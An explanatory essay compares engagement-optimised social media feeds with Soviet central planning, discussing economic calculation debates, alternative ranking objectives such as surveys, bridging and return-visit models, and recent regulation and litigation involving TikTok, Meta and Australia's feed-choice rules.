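Even if a feed leaves out much of what users value, it may not repeat the planners' failure, because dissatisfied users can leave. A Soviet builder who needed thin steel often had to take what the mill supplied, whereas a viewer who dislikes one video app can open another.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when firms didn't have to compete for them. Competition nearly eliminated this ratchet effect, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This suggests that a manager who knows people can go elsewhere has less freedom to exploit what their past behaviour reveals.

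Leaving a social network is harder than switching video apps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Privacy, Autonomy, and the Dissolution of Markets* explains that each new user makes a platform more attractive to others, which pushes the market towards a few large companies. Those companies also have an interest in making it hard to leave, and some people who wish the platform didn't exist stay because everyone else is on it.

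A company also learns very little from departures about what went wrong. A feed comes as a bundle, so people often can't reject one part of it without losing the rest. A user may dislike the angry posts but stay for her cousin's photographs, and her continued presence looks like approval of both. By contrast, when a shop sells apples and pears separately, its customers can stop buying pears and keep buying apples.

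Platforms also have an advantage over central planners in testing changes. A Soviet text, *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, describes how people judged an economic reform by comparing the enterprises that had adopted it with those that had not. The comparison was misleading because officials had moved the most efficient enterprises to the new system first. Suppose profits grew by 12 per cent in the reformed enterprises and 8 per cent in the others, but would have grown by 11 per cent in the reformed ones without the reform. The reform then added 1 percentage point, not 4. A platform can avoid this error by choosing at random which users get a change.

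But an experiment reliably measures a change's effect only on the outcome it tracks. If Soviet planners had run perfect experiments that measured steel output in tonnes, they would have found better ways to make heavy steel, and A/B tests on watch time have the same limitation.

A platform therefore need not fail as Soviet planning did, but it will probably neglect whatever its target omits until users leave in large numbers or the company starts to measure something else. The harm depends on what the target omits and how easily people can leave.

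### If large companies can plan

Some socialists draw the opposite lesson from large technology companies. They argue that planning can work because Amazon and Walmart already do it, using computers to coordinate production and deliveries in companies larger than many national economies. Megger cites *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, as a leading statement of this view.

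Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has made a similar prediction. According to Conversable Economist, he expects planned economies to grow over three decades because, with enough data and AI, planners may be able to find the market's "invisible hand". He says he doesn't mean a return to Soviet planning.

In New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, Evgeny Morozov hopes that digital feedback could help people coordinate production and consumption better than prices do. A price compresses everything a buyer wants into one number, while a ride-sharing service can also ask how chatty the passenger would like the driver to be. He also describes a rival argument, in which today's technology markets are called "Gosplan 2.0", after the Soviet planning agency, because investors have subsidised so many services that prices no longer reflect costs.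 If a ride costs $20 to provide and investors pay $8 of it, the rider can learn very little from the $12 fare about the resources the trip uses.

The Austrian-school economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela (2023) reject the socialists' inference, arguing that advocates of planning by computer mistake a problem of knowledge for one of calculation. Assuming that a planner has perfect knowledge and that nothing ever changes, they say, assumes the calculation problem away. Markets matter because people don't yet know which products will succeed or what new methods will cost, and they find out by trying.

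Walmart plans internally but still depends on market prices and competition. It can compare two suppliers of toothpaste because both quote prices, and it learns that it has misjudged its customers when they shop elsewhere. A Walmart that owned every factory and shop in the world would have no outside prices or rivals to learn from. The company's success is good evidence that an organisation can coordinate millions of deliveries centrally, but much weaker evidence that one organisation could operate without a market around it.

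The reply also has limits. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, doubt that AI could match a market, but they point out that China grew rapidly with weak property rights and considerable state planning. Its government let firms produce for the market once they had met the state's goals, so they still had reasons to be efficient. This is hard to reconcile with Mises's view that state control would leave no room for entrepreneurs. It is easier to reconcile with Hayek's view, since many decisions remained local.

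Markets also waste a great deal. Gmeiner and Harper report that around 40 per cent of new consumer products fail, and about half the American businesses founded in 2012 did not survive five years. They think markets have done better than planners because losses shut down bad ventures quickly. This correction works poorly for a feed if a harmful feature raises advertising revenue, because the company then profits from the feature.

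Gmeiner and Harper argue that phones, sensors and payment records already supply much of the information that earlier central planners lacked, and that AI can process more of it. They still see errors as a serious problem, because a wrong figure for one material affects the plans for every product that uses it, and those plans then generate more bad data. An AI planner would also have to preserve people's incentives to work and invent. If it could achieve any goal it was given, its success would depend on the choice of goal, which they call a political matter.

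Megger argues against computerised planning partly on the philosophical ground that a computer can manipulate symbols but can't understand the meaning that people attach to goods. His example is the word "soup", which people use easily although nobody can define it precisely. This seems a weak objection to prediction, because language models use such words without definitions, and a recommender can predict who will order soup without understanding what soup means. His point that people buy the same good for different purposes is stronger. One buyer may use a laptop as a tool and another may use it as a toy, and a record of the purchase doesn't show which.

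### Computing a plan and choosing what to maximise

Shalizi, a statistician, separates the difficulty of calculating a plan from the difficulty of agreeing what the plan is for. On the calculation, he uses a guarantee for the fastest methods of linear programming known in 2012. With *n* variables, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of steps is roughly proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

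If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of variables, n, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem a thousand times larger then takes about 30 billion times as long to solve. Allowing an error of 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent only halves the work.

In 2012, a good program could solve a planning problem with 12 million variables, one for each Soviet product, in a few minutes. Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take roughly a thousand years. He adds that calculating the right prices is as hard as calculating the plan, so Lange's scheme doesn't avoid the problem. Fixed costs make planning harder still because they introduce all-or-nothing choices, such as whether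 to run a flight, and no generally fast method exists for solving problems with such choices.

Better computers and algorithms could shrink this obstacle. They cut the time needed to solve one production problem by a factor of about 43 million, from an estimated 82 years in 1988 to about a minute in 2003. Another improvement of that size would cut Shalizi's thousand years to about twelve minutes. But even then, the plan would take over 700,000 years if it had to cover a million separate places and times instead of a thousand.

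This difficulty hardly arises for a feed. The platform can rank each user's feed separately, so the amount of ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. A ride-hailing company has to consider nearby riders together, but it doesn't have to coordinate rides in Prague with rides in Paris. An economy is harder to divide up, because a worker or a tonne of steel assigned to one industry isn't available to any other.

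Shalizi's point about goals applies much more directly to feeds. Before anyone can calculate the best plan, someone has to decide how many towels are worth one nappy, and do the same for millions of other goods. Kantorovich often avoided this by asking for as much as possible of a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel, but someone still has to choose that ratio.

Voting doesn't fully solve this. Citizens could vote for a summary of a plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, and each detail involves further choices about what matters. Similarly, when Facebook decided in 2018 to promote meaningful contact with friends, it still had to choose how many likes a comment should be worth, and these weights determined which posts rose.

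A private company can choose an objective more easily than a central planner can, because it can maximise profit. Shalizi says that planning inside a firm is possible because this goal is "both unambiguous and blinkered". A platform's engineers can agree that a change made money even when they disagree about whether it was good for anyone. Their agreement makes the company governable, but it doesn't show how well off users are.

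Markets also weight people implicitly, by what they can pay, and an engagement target similarly weights them by how much attention they give. Someone who scrolls for four hours a day contributes eight times as much viewing time as someone who scrolls for half an hour, so a company that maximises total viewing time gains eight times as much from the same percentage increase in the first person's use. The target gives the most weight to the person it serves worst if the heavier user is also the one who most wants to cut down.

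### Whether AI centralises knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether Hayek's argument still holds if machines can collect and process much of the local knowledge he had in mind. They model a headquarters and several local managers, such as the owners of a café chain and the manager of each café. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés, but only the local manager knows what the neighbourhood likes.

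In the model, local ownership works better as long as the manager can't pass on her knowledge of local tastes. An oven is worth little to headquarters without someone who knows what to bake in it. A manager who owns the oven also has more reason to learn local tastes, because she keeps the oven even if she falls out with headquarters. AI changes this if it lets headquarters learn those tastes from sales records and other data.

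Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. Central ownership is sure to do better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local managers and K is the number of cafés that headquarters can handle at once. Coordination multiplies the return on each manager's investment by λ, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone. With 11 cafés and α at 0.5, the condition holds when λ is above 8.8 if headquarters can handle only two cafés, and when λ is above 1.6 if AI lets it handle all 11. Central ownership can also do better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

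The early evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and give out free samples. Walmart linked its shops by satellite from 1987, and its central managers came to decide what each shop would stock. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. These examples are consistent with the model, but the chains grew for other reasons too, and all of them bought and sold in markets.

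Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for exceptions, such as decisions that have to be made faster than a signal can travel, and cases where laws or preferences keep people in charge. Goldfarb makes a more basic objection in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, which is that AI could also give a single restaurant the hard-to-transfer knowledge that headquarters has about marketing and supply chains. The owner might then forecast demand as well as a chain does and have less reason to join one. Goldfarb also questions extending a model of a firm to whole economies. Whether AI does more to centralize or decentralize decisions probably depends on who has access to the best systems and the data. Acemoglu adds that if most people get their information from the same few AI models, a market may no longer use dispersed knowledge in the way Hayek described.

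Recommenders have already moved some local knowledge to the centre. A video shop clerk might once have known that a regular customer liked slow Swedish thrillers, and a streaming company can now infer this from viewing records. But the model assumes that everyone wants the output that coordination increases, as headquarters and the café manager both want to sell more cakes. A platform and its users may want different things, and knowing more about the users then helps the platform get what it wants.

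### How much of the comparison holds

The comparison with Soviet planning is useful for some faults of a feed and misleading for others.

| Soviet problem | Does a social media feed share it? |
| --- | --- |
| Planners neglect what the target omits | Yes |
| Someone at the centre has to choose the weights | Yes |
| Producers game the target | Yes, mainly creators |
| Dissatisfied people can't leave | Partly, because their friends stay |
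| Targets lump different needs together | Much less, because predictions are personal |
| Factories lack essential inputs | No, because a post can reach any number of people |

Ride-hailing and online shopping are further from central planning than a feed is, because people pay for each trip or product and can refuse a bad offer. Their prices still don't reflect what buyers want but can't afford, or what they will later regret buying. The care programme in the previous section is closer to the Soviet case, because its patients don't pay for a place and can't easily move to another programme.

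The fault doesn't lie in central control itself, so more competition or more prices may not correct it. Competition would help users who stay only because they have nowhere else to go. But in Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that compete for scarce attention can make one another more addictive. Charging for each video wouldn't stop anyone from buying one more on impulse. Users who regret how much they watch could be no better off with ten small platforms that all maximise viewing time than with one large one.

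## Replacing or correcting the engagement objective

A more direct remedy is to change the objective. A company can add better signals to its ranking score, rank for something other than engagement, or let users decide, and courts and regulators can push it to make these changes. Each change replaces one proxy with another, which people may again learn to game and which may again represent some users better than others.

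### Asking a few viewers and predicting the rest

YouTube has changed its main proxy twice. It once favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles, and in 2012 it switched to watch time. In a 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, wrote that people can watch for a long time and feel that they wasted their time. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counted their watch time as "valued" only if they gave the video four or five.

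Most views never lead to a survey answer, so the company trains a model on the answers it has. Each training example pairs a viewer's history and a video's features with the viewer's rating. The model can then estimate the probability that any viewer would rate any video highly. The ranking formula uses this estimate in the same way as the predicted probability of a like. For example, a platform could multiply the estimate by the predicted viewing time.

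| | Predicted minutes | Chance of four or five stars | Minutes × chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prank compilation | 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Repair tutorial | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The compilation ranks first by viewing time alone, but the tutorial ranks first if the platform multiplies viewing time by the survey estimate. If the platform instead adds the estimate to the minutes, the tutorial ranks first only if the estimate has a weight above 7.5. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction while giving satisfaction too little weight to change the ranking.

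The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. If half of a video's viewers liked it, and 4 per cent of those who liked it answer but only 1 per cent of the rest do, then 80 per cent of the answers will be favourable. This bias doesn't change how videos rank by rating if it is the same for every video, but it can if it varies, for example because a political commentator's fans answer far more often than other creators' viewers.

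Creators will find surveys harder to game than comments, because they can't choose who receives a survey. The company can influence the results more easily through its choice of wording, since "Did you enjoy this?" will get more favourable answers than "Was this a good use of your evening?" Surveys also do little to help readers who enjoy false news, because they will rate it highly. And surveys can favour content that flatters people, as when the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit dropped many posts by readers' political opponents.

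Companies can add other signals to engagement when ranking content without losing users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, collects public evidence after a day-long workshop of experts from companies and universities. They conclude that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, but adding measures of quality and surveys about individual posts can keep even more of them. This suggests that some companies rely on engagement more than is good for their business.

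The evidence that users end up better off is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes seldom alter satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Leaving Instagram altogether improved people's well-being by about 0.04 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula, detecting an effect of that size takes 10,000 survey responses per group, so if 2 per cent of users respond, each group needs 500,000 users.

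### Working back from one button

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to interpret behaviour without a survey. People may like a post out of politeness or reply out of rage, but they rarely ask to see less of what they value. The researchers therefore used Twitter's button for seeing less of something as an *anchor*, a rare action with a clear meaning that helps to interpret common actions with unclear ones.

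In the simplest version of this idea, nobody presses the button on a post they value, and people press it on the same fraction *c* of unwanted posts, whatever else they do with them. Then, for posts that users treat in a particular way,

share that users didn't want = share that drew a press / *c*

Suppose *c* is 2 per cent, meaning that users press the button on 2 per cent of the posts they don't want. If they press it on 1.2 per cent of the posts they open and abandon within seconds, then 60 per cent of those posts were unwanted. If they press it on 0.1 per cent of the posts they like, only 5 per cent of those were unwanted. The platform can then rank posts by how likely the user is to value them, even though most users have never pressed the button. Milli, Belli and Hardt applied a more elaborate model to data from millions of Twitter users and qualitatively evaluated how well it captured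 value.

The weak point is treating *c* as a constant. People absorbed in a furious argument may be less likely to stop and press the button, even if they later wish they had never seen the post. Their *c* would be lower than other people's, so the formula would make furious arguments look better than they are. The method also depends on the minority who know the button exists, and organised groups could press it on their opponents' posts.

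### Inferring value from return visits

People often can't stop once they start scrolling, but they may decide more calmly whether to open an app again next week. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, uses this difference to separate the two systems in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. It assumes that content appealing to either system brings people back, but that the pull of moreish content fades sooner.

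The model predicts how often a user will open the app at any moment:

visit rate = base rate + sum over past sessions of (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*))

Here *s* is the time since a session, *a*₁ is how many extra visits the session will directly cause through impulse, and *a*₂ is how many it will directly cause because the content was useful. The impulse effect fades at rate *b*₁, and the usefulness effect fades at a slower rate, *b*₂. Suppose *b*₁ is 2 per day and *b*₂ is 0.1 per day, and compare a moreish session (*a*₁ = 0.4, *a*₂ = 0.1) with a useful one (*a*₁ = 0.1, *a*₂ = 0.4).

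| Extra visits caused | In the first day | In the next 29 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moreish session | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Useful session | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Both sessions cause about half an extra visit within a month, so only the timing of return visits, and not their number, can distinguish them. The moreish session would score higher on a test of whether people came back the next day.

The platform doesn't observe these numbers, so it estimates them from each user's visits. It starts with a description of each item as a list of numbers, as Phoenix does on X. It then gives each user two matching lists, one for impulse and one for utility, chosen to make the user's pattern of visits most likely. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only one solution fits, so enough data will separate the two motives. The platform can then rank items by the utility list alone. On simulated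 data, this gave users much more utility than ranking by engagement did, but the simulation followed the model's own assumptions.

The assumption that impulse fades quickly may not hold for real users. The phone experiment found habits that lasted for weeks, and this model would count them as utility. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction. The collective trap would cause a similar error, since a student who returns every week because her friends are there looks just like one who loves the app. The model could also underestimate utility, since someone who learns to fix a tap from one excellent video may not need to come back for years.

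A platform can also easily inflate return visits by sending more notifications. Still, return visits are one of the few welfare signals a company might adopt out of self-interest, because advertisers pay for visits.

### Rewarding agreement between opponents

*Bridging* means ranking content higher if people who usually disagree both approve of it. X uses the idea for Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. A plain average of the volunteers' ratings would favour whichever side had more raters. X instead fits a model to the ratings. Leaving out the terms for how generous each rater is, it looks like this:

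rating = quality + rater's position × note's slant

The model estimates raters' political positions from their past ratings, which is possible because people who agree about one note tend to agree about others. Suppose 90 raters are at position −1 and 10 are at +1.

| | Approval at −1 | Approval at +1 | Plain average | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
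| Note B | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Note A has the higher average because it has more supporters, but the model attributes much of that support to slant, so Note B wins.

A platform could treat likes in a feed the same way. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that engagement from diverse users is a useful sign of quality. The closest evidence comes from the reranking experiment on X and the tie-breaking rule in the Twitter audit. Both are encouraging but indirect, because they reduced hostility, and promoting posts that both sides like may have a different effect.

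To game a bridging score, a group would have to rate like its opponents for a while and then approve its own side's posts. That is slower than voting many times, but the delay would hardly hinder automated accounts. A more serious weakness is that agreement isn't the same as truth or importance. Sound medical advice scores badly if one side rejects it, and a small religious minority's problem may interest neither of the large groups that determine the score, while posts about puppies would score very well. Bridging therefore seems better suited to political posts and corrections than to a whole feed. It would probably reduce the engagement that comes from quarrels.

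### Controls that users can set

Companies increasingly let people edit their feeds directly. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which Meta launched for short videos in December 2025, lists the topics it has inferred from a user's behaviour and lets the user change them. This kind of control suits the temptation model because people can set it before a tempting video appears.

Explicit negative feedback helps only if the ranking continues to take it into account. Origo's *A TikTok egyik legfontosabb gombja nem is működik mindig?* (2026) describes a test of TikTok's "Not interested" button by computer scientists at Northeastern University. They trained automated accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by having each watch more than 200 videos on the topic. Some accounts then marked unwanted videos as "Not interested", while the others scrolled past them. The button mostly worked better than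 scrolling at first, but once the accounts stopped pressing it, the rejected topics soon returned, with cooking coming back especially fast.

How quickly the effect of a refusal fades matters a great deal in Shirali's model of training a feed. In the earlier example, the listener lost 8 once by refusing the distracting singer and gained 2 on every later occasion. If the refusal affects only the next three songs, the gain is 6, and even an infinitely patient listener should give up. The effect would have to last for more than four songs for refusing to be worthwhile. Someone who stops pressing the button may therefore have sensibly decided that the button does too little, and a platform could easily conclude that they had changed their mind about the content.

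Automated accounts have no real interests, and they can't show how often people would press the button in ordinary use. In their review, Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use controls over ranking, but that the preferences expressed through them agree well with survey answers. The controls are hard for outsiders to game, but a company can make them slow, vague or difficult to find, and then cite low usage as evidence that people are content.

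### Feeds without profiling

A law can require a simpler alternative to the ranked feed. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, as the Cypriot newspaper Politis notes. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a list of popular items, which would have all the problems of the urn. According to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*, the rule had a poor start because regulators thought platforms had made opting out too complicated.

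Under draft legislation that the Australian government released on 8 September 2026, platforms would have to send new and existing users a notification asking what their default feed should contain. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026) lists the options as personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators a user follows. A company that breaches the draft's wider duty of care could have to pay up to A$109.2 million. Politis reports that platforms would also have to turn off personalised feeds and endless scrolling for under-16s.

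How many people would switch is uncertain. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, only one in five said they would turn personalised recommendations off if they could, according to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*. But in a poll of Americans reported in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent preferred a chronological feed and 26 per cent an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred the algorithmic feed and 38 per cent the chronological one, but the poll doesn't show whether they get more out of ranking than other people do or whether ranking made them heavy users.

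The default will probably matter more than either poll, as it seems to have with Instagram's break reminder. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that most experts would have preferred personalisation to be off by default, but expected a fierce reaction from the companies. Under the draft Bill, someone who swipes the notification away will presumably keep the ranked feed.

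Mosseri claims that engagement can halve on a chronological feed. If it did, total engagement would fall by roughly 10 per cent if a fifth of users switched, and by 1.5 per cent if 3 per cent switched. Those users would also lose the ranking's safeguards.

Digi, which represents technology companies in Australia, said it supports meaningful choice but that personalisation makes services more relevant and useful, Politis reports. The White House objected more strongly, with a spokesman including the plan among the fines and "other forms of extortion" that it opposes, according to PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026). The communications minister, Anika Wells, expects many people to keep the algorithm and says the government respects that choice. The government put the draft out for consultation and planned to introduce a bill in Parliament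 by the end of 2026.

### The European case against viewing time

European regulators have gone further and objected to one of the signals in the ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, addresses how TikTok's feed shows people more videos about sadness, isolation or body image when they linger on such videos. In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

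Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One video about what a thin person eats in a day may be harmless, but hundreds in a row may not be. This claim is about repetition and mood, while the one about YouTube and radicalisation is about escalation and political views, so the experiments that found little change in viewers' politics are weak evidence against it.

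The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The Commission found that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' requests to see less of something. For example, if a hypothetical formula added 0.01 to a video's score for each predicted second of viewing and gave a predicted press of "not interested" a weight of −1, 100 predicted seconds would offset even a certain press.

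| | Predicted seconds | Chance of a press | Score | Score without viewing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme dieting video | 30 | 10% | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Cookery video | 8 | 1% | +0.07 | −0.01 |

The user rejects the dieting videos ten times as often as the cookery videos, but the dieting videos rank first because she can't stop watching them. If the ranking ignored viewing time, the cookery videos would rank first.

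The remedy has limits. Someone with an eating disorder may like and search for dieting videos, so her explicit preferences could sustain the loop. The Commission itself mentions both likes and viewing among the signals that TikTok misreads. Likes are also easier for creators to solicit than viewing time. TikTok would also lose its most plentiful signal, so new users would probably wait longer for a feed that suits them.

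A more basic difficulty is that a company can remove viewing time from its ranking formula and still maximise it through A/B tests. TikTok, for example, could try a hundred sets of weights for likes, follows and shares, and launch whichever set kept people watching longest. An inspector who read the code would find no mention of viewing time. A rule about the objective therefore has to cover how a company chooses the weights as well as what the formula contains.

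The same gap may affect the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. According to Martin, it would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. A platform might comply with the letter of such a rule by adding a survey term with a tiny weight.

Regulators also need a way to measure whether a feed has improved, and this measure is also a proxy. TikTok's risk report for 2025 describes "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the company partly based its rating of the remaining risk on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals don't measure whether it works. TikTok's report also measures user controls by how many people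 adopt them, not by their effect. A count of similar videos in a row would be a more direct measure of dispersion, but a platform could satisfy it by alternating dieting videos with football, and half the feed would still be about dieting.

A control group can properly measure a safeguard's effect if the company tracks the right outcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, relays a Bloomberg report on a sealed document. TikTok had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from 10 per cent of its American users, about 15 million people, to measure its effect on engagement. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Nobody can know whether the change would have saved him. But if engagement was all that TikTok measured,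 the test could show only the safeguard's effect on the business, and a far smaller group would have been enough for that.

Báo Gia Lai's *EU yêu cầu TikTok điều chỉnh thuật toán* reports that TikTok calls the Commission's findings inaccurate and says they misrepresent how the platform and its protections work. Outsiders can't easily judge this dispute. Officials told journalists that they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but they kept their methods secret so that platforms couldn't game the tests. The decision isn't final. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and a confirmed breach could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) sets out a separate preliminary finding from February 2026 on infinite scroll, autoplay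 and other addictive features, including the personalised recommender.

### Making harm expensive

American courts have made the consequences of the engagement objective costly for companies. The Los Angeles jury that found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 assigned 70 per cent of the $6 million in damages to Meta. The sums are trivial for both companies, but DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* reports that thousands of similar claims are pending. If 2,000 of them ended the same way, Meta alone would owe $8.4 billion. Both companies disputed the verdict, and Meta's appeal could still overturn the finding against it.

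A damages award leaves the company to decide what to maximise instead of engagement. In principle this is an advantage, since its engineers know more than a jury about how to make a feed less harmful. But a company can also try to avoid damages by gathering less evidence. Most of the internal documents at the trial came from Meta, which had studied its users at length, Hindustan Times reports. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to ask teenagers how they feel, and the company would then lack the information it needs for a better objective.

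Meta's multistate settlement of August 2026 is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate settlement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the multistate deal on 26 August, the day the parties announced it. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

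Only one of the main terms directly concerns ranking. Users under 18 will be able to choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, and parents who use Meta's supervision tools can make it the default. Otherwise, Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* explains, Meta can keep its personalised recommendations and the algorithms behind its main feeds. Most of the other terms limit how long teenagers use the apps:

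| Term | What changes for under-18s |
| --- | --- |
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, unless a parent allows more |
| Night | Most features blocked from midnight to 6 am by default |
| Pauses | A prompt after 15 minutes of continuous use |
| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can keep it off |
| Likes | Counts hidden by default |

A time limit caps the harm from moreishness but doesn't improve what people see within the limit. A feed that filled the permitted two hours with videos and left out friends' news, as in the earlier example, would still comply with the settlement. Most moderate users will also never reach the limit. Hindustan Times cites court filings in which Instagram set a target of 40 minutes of use a day per user for 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 by 2026, both well under two hours.

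*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who make related complaints. One of them, Meetali Jain of the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, says the deal relies too heavily on parents instead of confronting default algorithms. Meta's own research gives her some support. Project MYST, a survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, found that common parental controls had little measurable effect on compulsive use, according to Hindustan Times. The settlement's limits may work better than those controls because they apply unless a parent lifts them.

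They also ease the collective trap during those hours, which no individual setting can do. A teenager who puts her phone away at midnight may miss what her friends are saying, but she misses much less if the feed shuts off for all of them at once. Private messages remain available, though, and teenagers can move to another app.

An unusual clause makes roughly 30 per cent of the settlement money depend on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making payments of their own, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among the rivals. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out what happens if they join: Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 pm to 7 am. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the framework groundbreaking but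 said its success depends on other platforms following, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). He has a point, since time that teenagers don't spend on Instagram may go to TikTok, as it largely did when researchers paid people to leave, though Meta also has a commercial interest in its competitors bearing the same costs.

An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's data and staff. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers are unlikely to see whether the changes work. Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, but it must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness.

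The payments alone give Meta little reason to abandon the engagement objective. Spread evenly over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives as $201 billion. If a better objective for all users cut revenue by 2 per cent, it would cost Meta more than twice as much each year as the settlement.
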